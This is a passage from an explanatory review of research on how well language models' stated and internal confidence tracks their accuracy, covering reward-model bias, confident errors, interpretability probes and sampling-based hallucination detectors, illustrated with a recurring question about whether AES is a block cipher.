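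The test also makes doubt unusually easy to justify, because its questions are visibly obscure. Most people asked the colour of a kiosk in Madrid would realise that they probably don't know. A question about AES looks easy, so a model that has the answer wrong gets no such hint from the wording. A model with well-calibrated confidence on obscure questions may therefore still be overconfident when it is wrong about familiar ones.

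A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable when the network has better information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence lie in almost unrelated directions. The next section covers studies of internal activity like this one.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference training could inflate stated confidence if the people or models that compare responses favour confident ones. In RLHF, a reward model learns to score responses from human choices between them, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models are biased towards confident responses.

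Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from a benchmark, one preferred and one rejected, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. Reward models consistently scored a response higher than an identical copy with a lower confidence number. This is reasonable for a good response, but it also happened with the rejected ones. When the rejected response had a high number and the preferred one had a low number, the reward models chose the rejected response much more often than before.

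They also used a set of common-sense questions to compare models' stated confidence before and after preference training. It varied fairly widely before training and was concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

They write in their summary that standard RLHF degraded calibration, but the effect was less consistent than that. For Llama 3 8B, the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence was already too high. For Mistral 7B, most of the changes were small. Both models were badly overconfident before RLHF. When Llama 3 8B had to answer school mathematics problems directly, it was right 12% of the time with a calibration error of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%.

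Adding a confidence number to a response also differs from writing it in an assertive tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. They relied on 96% of answers beginning "I am certain it's", 64% of those beginning "I believe it's", and 4% of those beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If the people who rate responses for training react in the same way, training will reward a model more for sounding certain than for admitting doubt, unless the raters check the facts.

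Experiments that vary the reward give more direct evidence that rewards can cause overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes ranging from ones that encourage overconfidence to ones that encourage underconfidence. Three small models generally became less overconfident as the schemes shifted toward encouraging underconfidence. The exception was one model on one dataset, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results. A reward for correctness alone left Qwen 2.5 3B overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left it well calibrated.

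Together, these studies make it likely that post-training can teach a model to sound more certain than it should. They don't show how large the effect is in current commercial models, whose developers may use different rewards.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Low confidence can warn of errors caused by missing knowledge, but a model can also be wrong about something it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which a model made this kind of error with certainty. In the terms used earlier, these errors are overridden knowledge with a high token probability.

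They began with short factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave exactly the right words six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put the same question after a different introduction:

- In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project.
- In the other, Alice asks questions and Bob answers. Bob is the weaker student, he needs only half marks to pass, and the text contains spelling mistakes.

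If the greedy answer was now wrong, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers have the same meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold. For example, Mistral-Instruct correctly answered "Scholastic Inc" when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. It answered the more familiar question of who wrote the book, much as models in the negation tests still named New Delhi when asked what was not the capital of India.

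However, some of the "certain" errors are less convincing. The threshold for certainty could be as low as 0.5, and the examples from base models have probabilities of 0.31 to 0.49. In two of the six published examples, the answer marked wrong also looks defensible. One is "species richness" for the number of species in an area, and the other is Molly Parker for the mother in *Lost in Space*, whom she played in the 2018 series. Simhi and colleagues had already removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to exclude synonyms and similar cases.

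Some errors will also almost inevitably fall above the threshold, because even the best threshold usually lets some through unless the measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly. The results are more interesting if the same questions keep producing confident errors, because noise wouldn't cause that repetition.

Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the questions that produced high-certainty errors after each introduction. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions in either set were in both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. But its least certain errors overlapped almost as much, at 23%. The difference was clearer for Mistral-Instruct, at 36% for high-certainty errors and 14% for the least certain ones. Some questions seem prone to produce confident mistakes, at least in the post-trained model.

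### The same test with neutral prompts

The story about Alice and Bob encourages wrong answers, so we may learn little from it about normal use. *HACK*, the team's follow-up paper (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added ordinary instructions, including requests to be accurate. The team also wrote 56 realistic prompts, and people who reviewed a sample rated it neutral.

The models still gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they knew the answers to. Gemma 2 9B correctly named a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when told to be fully correct and factual. The error rates were only slightly lower with neutral prompts than with the Alice and Bob prompts, so the errors don't depend on a prompt in which a wrong answer would be excusable.

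Of these errors, 9% to 43% were above the certainty threshold. The table shows the shares for Mistral 7B with the realistic prompts.

| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, Instruct | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

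These percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, so it made high-certainty errors on roughly 1% of them, with certainty measured by first-token probability. The figure for Natural Questions was nearly 4%. The chance of such an error on any one question is low, but a user who asks hundreds is likely to see some.

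Instruction tuning raised the probabilities of Mistral's wrong answers. About 20% of the base version's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the Instruct version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. A fixed cutoff would therefore miss many more errors after tuning. But the table uses a separate threshold for each model, and the share of errors it counts as certain rose in four comparisons and fell in two. Tuning also raised the probabilities of right answers, so a threshold set for the tuned model can catch some of the errors that a fixed cutoff would miss. This fits the earlier result that changing the temperature largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration.

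Six right answers are also debatable evidence of knowledge. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass that test in 53% of cases, and some of its later errors would then be ordinary variation in its answers. The knowledge test also included three solved examples in the prompt, while the later test included only one, so the introduction wasn't the only thing that changed.

Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity towards a pattern associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly six times out of six, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions they had always got wrong. The two groups of errors therefore differ, although most errors in both remained.

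Different models also failed on different questions. Among questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A single list of questions that cause errors therefore won't work for every model, and if one model says AES is not a block cipher, that is little evidence that another will.

The two studies come from largely the same team and use the same method, so *HACK* extends the first result more than it independently confirms it.

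### Larger models and partial evidence

Most of the models in both studies had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma 2 27B, was about as certain of its errors as Gemma 2 9B, and sometimes slightly more so. This suggests that a modest increase in size doesn't solve the problem, but the result can't be extrapolated to frontier models, which are much larger, have had far more post-training and often reason before they answer.

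The method is also hard to apply to frontier models, because their token probabilities are often hidden and may not be very informative after a long chain of reasoning. Researchers could still find questions that a frontier model answers correctly every time, change the introduction, and record the stated confidence of any wrong answers. ConfidenceBench didn't test this, so its good results for the best models don't show how they behave when something makes them give a wrong answer to a question they can normally answer.

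Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, tests commercial models and argues that stronger ones make confident errors more often. He also claims that giving a model one of the facts it needs can increase these errors before further facts reduce them. If so, a user who mentions that counter mode produces a keystream might get a more confident denial that AES is a block cipher than a user who mentions nothing.

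The main experiment used 160 questions that each needed three linked facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received some retrieved documents plus zero, one, two or three of the facts. Lathkar's score rose from 0.613 with no facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. He interprets the rise as the model committing to a line of reasoning and confidently filling in the rest.

The evidence is weak. With 160 questions, a score of this kind has a standard error of at least about 0.04, so a rise of 0.043 could easily be random variation. The reported tests compare each score with chance level, not with the other scores. The pattern also varied between models. Claude Haiku's score peaked with two facts, and Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise with one.

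A more basic problem is that the score doesn't measure confidence in wrong answers. Lathkar estimated confidence from hedging phrases and the number of names in an answer, and checked whether this estimate was higher on questions where a second, more elaborate retrieval system had done better than the first. The second system can do better even when the first system's answer is partly right. Lathkar also kept these labels fixed as he added facts, so an answer that became correct and more specific could raise the score. A proper test would require marking every answer right or wrong after each added fact and counting the confident errors.

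## What the model's internal activity shows

The tests so far used only the text a model writes and the probabilities of its tokens. With an openly available model, researchers can also record the activity inside the network while it answers. If that activity shows that the model lacks a fact, we need to explain why it answers anyway. There is good evidence that the activity shows this when a question is about an obscure name, but much weaker evidence when the model makes a mistake about a familiar subject such as AES.

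### Reading the activity and changing it

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. Each layer updates the numbers, and the final version determines the probability of each possible next token. Researchers call the list at a given layer a hidden state.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

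*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

To train an error probe, researchers collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and adjust **w** and *b* until *p* is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. They then test the probe on new answers.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about errors, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information. To find out what affects the output, researchers strengthen, weaken or replace part of the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

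### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal activity that tracks whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

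Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

These features also affected the answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question about unknown names. When they removed it, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

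The features came from the base model but influenced refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of refusing.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model responds to a user, and features for known names suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him, but it answered basketball when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

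A familiar name can also suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened these features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

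This explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

"AES" is a very familiar name in technical text. If the same mechanism applies to it, the name would switch off the model's default of declining to answer, whether or not the model has the fact right. This is an inference, since neither study reports a test on AES. It would explain why the model answers, but not why it answers "no".

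Some signals are more specific than name recognition. In a chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, the feature activated on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports patterns that distinguish individual facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong.

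### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why such signals often fail to stop an answer. They measured a model's preference just before it wrote its first token. They listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

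Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

The margin is the logit of the top answering token minus the logit of the top abstaining token, where logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. A margin of zero or more means that the top answering token is at least as probable as the top abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answering token was exp(3.25), or about 26, times as probable as its top abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

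The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, such as ones about future events. Each SQuAD 2.0 question is about a passage that may not contain the answer. Each MuSiQue question requires several documents, one of which may be missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

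To find out which parts of the network affect this choice, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate, ranging from off to on, on each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes it at each token. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Most gates opened under the first pressure and closed under the second.

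The components that did not switch on or off under pressure form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a median of 5.2% of each network. Those that stayed on count as promoting commitment, and those that stayed off count as promoting abstention.

The commitment components tended to come earlier in the network. The contributions built up in favour of answering through the first 80% of the network's depth, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, the total then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that followed was too late and too weak to make the model abstain.

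The table shows the effect of amplifying each group up to three times. Its baseline rate of unsupported answers is slightly higher than the 27% above.

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Stronger commitment components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Stronger abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Amplifying the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals. Amplifying the abstention components even a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

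Removing the commitment components flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), and lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components therefore push towards an answer and also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to answer, using only the contributions of the circuit's components. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the margin. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states, averaged about 79%, so much of the gain is possible without finding the circuit.

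Most of the gain came from declining fewer answerable questions, 12.7% instead of 32.0%. If half the questions were answerable, which fits the published error rates, the rate of unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. On two new benchmarks, the network beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

The study has limited bearing on the AES question because that question has an answer. "Yes" and "No" both count as answering tokens, so a large margin could precede either a correct answer or a denial. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats the correctness of an answer separately from the answerability of a question.

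### Probes for wrong answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied wrong answers to answerable questions. They trained probes on four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that ranged from trivia to mathematics.

The probe worked best when it read the activity at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B Instruct on the trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token. It was already 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The best AUROC from token probabilities was 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's advantage over token probabilities was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

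*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) argues that the two locations are useful because a probe can draw on information flowing from the question or on information in the generated answer. The paper examines this explanation in 12 models.

Probes worked much less well on new kinds of task. A probe trained on one dataset usually beat chance on another, but rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no training. Most of the exceptions involved tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia questions might therefore work on questions about AES, but it may not work on a proof or a summary.

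*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Semantic entropy is how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question. Measuring it directly requires generating many answers, but a probe can estimate it from a single hidden state, even before the model answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is low, so even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the error.

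### Live detection

A probe can run while the model writes because it reads hidden states the model has already computed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes probes that score every token for signs of an invented name, date or citation. To create the training labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark the names and other details in long answers as supported or not.

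They tested a simple linear probe and a stronger version with LoRA, small trainable additions to the model's weights. LoRA can change the model's answers, although an extra penalty during training kept the change small. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
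| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included none of the medical or mathematical examples from these tests, so the results show better transfer than the earlier work did. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

These scores are still too low for many uses. On long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of invented details but wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. In an answer with 100 details, ten of them invented, such a probe would flag seven invented details and nine real ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

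Obeso and colleagues also made the model stop and abstain when a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions used earlier, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels, since a human checker agreed with Claude's labels on only 84% of 50 examples.

The probes also worked when one model read text that another had written, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so one model can be used to monitor another. But this also means that a high score doesn't necessarily reflect anything specific to the internal state of the model that wrote the text. The probe may partly be detecting that a claim looks implausible to the model reading it.

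A model's claim that AES is not a block cipher is a difficult case for this method. The sentence "AES is a stream cipher" contains no invented name, because AES and stream ciphers both exist. Only the relation between them is wrong, and Obeso and colleagues identify errors of this kind as a central limitation.

### Whether models know more than they say

Probes can also be used to compare several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model rarely gave the right answer or gave it about as often as a wrong one. The hidden states evidently contained information that the usual way of picking an answer didn't use.

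To measure this gap, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact using all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. Knowledge is the share of these pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. For external knowledge, the scores come from token probabilities, while for internal knowledge they can come from a probe. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the best external one.

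The AES question has only one pair of answers to rank, "yes" and "no". The invented model from earlier gives "yes" the higher probability, so its external knowledge is complete even though it sometimes answers "no". Hidden knowledge would require "no" to have the higher token probability while a probe scores "yes" higher, which would be good evidence of overridden knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first after the researchers added it to the list, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

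Saying the model "knows" the answer is a generous reading of this last result, because picking the right name from a list is easier than recalling it. The probe had also learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external scores had no such training, so part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about those types of question. The large difference between Llama and Gemma is another reason not to apply the 40% figure to other models.

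### Signals that resemble truth

A probe learns whatever feature separates the right and wrong answers in its training data, and that feature may not be truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann on two well-known probes. One dropped to chance accuracy when the test sentences were negated, and the other identified negation itself. "AES is not a block cipher" is a negated sentence, so either probe could give a misleading result on it.

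In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, even if the result is false. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, which can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct answer, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.

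Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

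| Signal in Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. Associated errors, which were hard to detect, therefore rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors.

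Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they are defined as errors that depend heavily on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity in measurements that the definition didn't use. Their conclusion is still slightly too strong, because an AUROC of 0.69 means the last token contains some information about which answers are wrong.

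*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The more often the names in a question and an answer appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models' wrong answers were. For the most strongly connected names, most detection methods did barely better than chance. These errors resemble the high-certainty errors described in the previous section.

This is the closest evidence on AES, though it is indirect. AES is a popular subject, and text about counter mode often mentions AES near the term "stream cipher". If a model answered "stream cipher" because of that association, its hidden states might closely resemble those that produce a correct answer.

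### Stable false beliefs and overridden knowledge

Probes also have trouble detecting when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to identify each group from a single answer. The probes recognised questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Some of these wrong answers may not reflect stable false beliefs, because the researchers didn't check whether the model repeated them when the questions were reworded.

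*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests false beliefs more directly by creating them. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that presented false statements as facts, then checked whether a truth probe could tell those statements from the models' genuine knowledge. For some statements, it could not. It could identify others, but that didn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words about surprise.

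A probe may therefore detect an unstable guess about AES but miss a stable false belief. A low error score is weak evidence that the answer is right, especially on a familiar subject. Developers could train a probe on statements about AES, but they would need the correct answers to do so, and with those answers they could check the model's answer directly.

Overridden knowledge can be hard to detect too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists, where each question depended on two facts. On questions where the model gave both facts correctly when asked about them separately, two detectors that read hidden states had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.57. A method that compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists reached 0.987, but the comparison isn't fair because this method had information that the other two lacked. For AES,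 however, the equivalent information is in a public standard.

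## Detecting wrong answers by resampling, rephrasing and checking sources

Most users of a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but they can ask it more questions, ask another model or look the answer up. Several detection methods require only these steps and, in some cases, token probabilities. They often catch guesses that change when the question is repeated or rephrased. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, users usually need a second model or an outside source to find the error.

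### Repeating the question

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This is harder to measure than it sounds, because "Correct" and "Yes, AES is a block cipher" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore counted meanings instead of strings:

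1. Sample several answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c *p*_c ln *p*_c

Another version weights the groups by token probability, but simple counting performed about as well and works through any chat interface.

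Suppose the invented AES model answers yes seven times and no three times. Its semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). That is close to the maximum for two groups, 0.69, which an even split would give. The entropy is 0 whether a model answers no all ten times or yes all ten times, so it can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

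The score also describes the question rather than any one answer, so the seven correct answers get the same warning as the three wrong ones. A user who has already received a denial should compare the new answers with it. If a model denies that AES is a block cipher in 5% of runs, all ten new answers will be yes about 60% of the time. Their entropy is then 0, but they all contradict the denial.

The original tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. The grouping could be too strict. It separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although either would have answered the question. For the same reason, it could separate an answer that adds AES's block size from a plain yes.

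To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The same process could check a paragraph about AES, with "How many bits does AES encrypt at a time?" as one of the questions.

### Errors that don't vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors and wrote that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

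Resampling misses self-consistent errors almost by definition. Their entropy is about zero because they never vary, while some correct answers do, so the entropy score can even be worse than chance at telling the two apart. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

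Not all of these errors are stable false beliefs. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which hides variation. A model that denies the AES fact 90% of the time at temperature 1 would give 15 denials in a row about 83% of the time at 0.5. They also worded the question the same way in every sample, so an error caused by that wording would count as self-consistent. This matches the earlier finding by Simhi and colleagues that some wrong answers have low semantic entropy even when the model can answer the question correctly.

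Results on newer models are also poor. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors on four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. In 39% to 99% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62.

The way they grouped the answers may explain some of this. They compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of checking whether the answers imply each other. By that measure, an answer with the wrong year can look almost identical to one with the right year. "AES is a block cipher" and "AES is not a block cipher" might also end up in one group. For a positively worded yes/no question, a tester can avoid the problem by asking for a one-word answer and counting the yeses and noes.

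Token probabilities recovered some of the missing information. A score called TopK adds the average uncertainty over the next token to the variation in average token log-probability between answers. With GPT-5.4, the interface returned only one candidate for each token, so the score included only the variation between answers. It still had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81. TopK can miss a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability.

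The best method overall was a classifier trained on both kinds of signal, which came first or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons. The classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of task. The datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Raising the temperature to produce more variation improved detection on one dataset and ruined it on another, so it isn't a dependable fix.

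### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can expose overridden knowledge that repeating it does not. The invented model described earlier denies the AES fact 90% of the time when the user mentions a professor, but only 1% otherwise. Ten runs of the professor message will most likely produce nine or ten denials, for an entropy of 0.33 or 0. Five runs with the professor and five without will most likely produce five denials and five correct answers, for an entropy of 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to reworded questions, but their experiments varied only the random sampling.

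A stricter version of this test checks whether the probabilities that a model gives to a claim and to its negation add up to 1, as they should. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "AES is a block cipher" and 0.6 to "AES is not a block cipher". The total is 1.5, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 that AES is a block cipher, while the first puts it at 0.9.

The check requires no knowledge of AES, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. It can also miss a firm false belief, which might produce 0.02 and 0.98, and it misses the unstable guesser's 0.7 and 0.3, because both pairs add up to 1. The check is best at catching a model that tends to accept, or reject, whatever claim it is given.

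*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) ran this test on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with 480 pairs of questions about texts. In one kind of pair, the model judged whether it was true that one sentence contradicted another, and then whether it was true that it did not. The totals were off by an average of 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with stated probabilities. For Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, they were off by 0.064.

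The direction of the error also depended on the method of reading the probabilities. Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs and "yes" for both in four. Its stated probabilities favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in ten. A tester should therefore not compare a token probability for a claim with a stated probability for its negation.

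Li and colleagues counted these violations but did not test whether they predict wrong answers. In Qwen's token probabilities, the violations were about as large when the model was confident as when it wasn't, so they may come from difficulty with the form of the question rather than missing knowledge. The problem may also be smaller in stronger models, since Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule almost perfectly.

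### Alternatives and linked facts

The same rule works for more than two claims. A person has only one year of birth, so a model's confidences of 60% in 1980 and 60% in 1990 are inconsistent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this rule to correct a model's confidence, in a method called DINCO. The model proposes alternatives to its answer and rates each one in a separate query. If the ratings add up to more than 1, DINCO divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. It then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

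Suppose a model is 90% sure that AES is a stream cipher, 80% sure that it is a block cipher and 30% sure that it is a public-key cipher. These add up to 200%, so its confidence in "stream cipher" falls to 45% before the averaging. If it gave the alternatives almost no probability, the 90% would hardly change.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. The first row uses the probability that the model gives to its answer being correct.

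| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own answer | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 |

Without token probabilities, DINCO was better calibrated than simple resampling but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same trade-off. A chat user who wants to know which answer to distrust may therefore do better with simple resampling. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that when DINCO could use token probabilities, about ten calls gave better calibration than 100 samples from Qwen3-8B on trivia questions.

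Linked facts make a more demanding test. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- "Any cipher that uses a key to transform fixed-size blocks is a block cipher": 0.95
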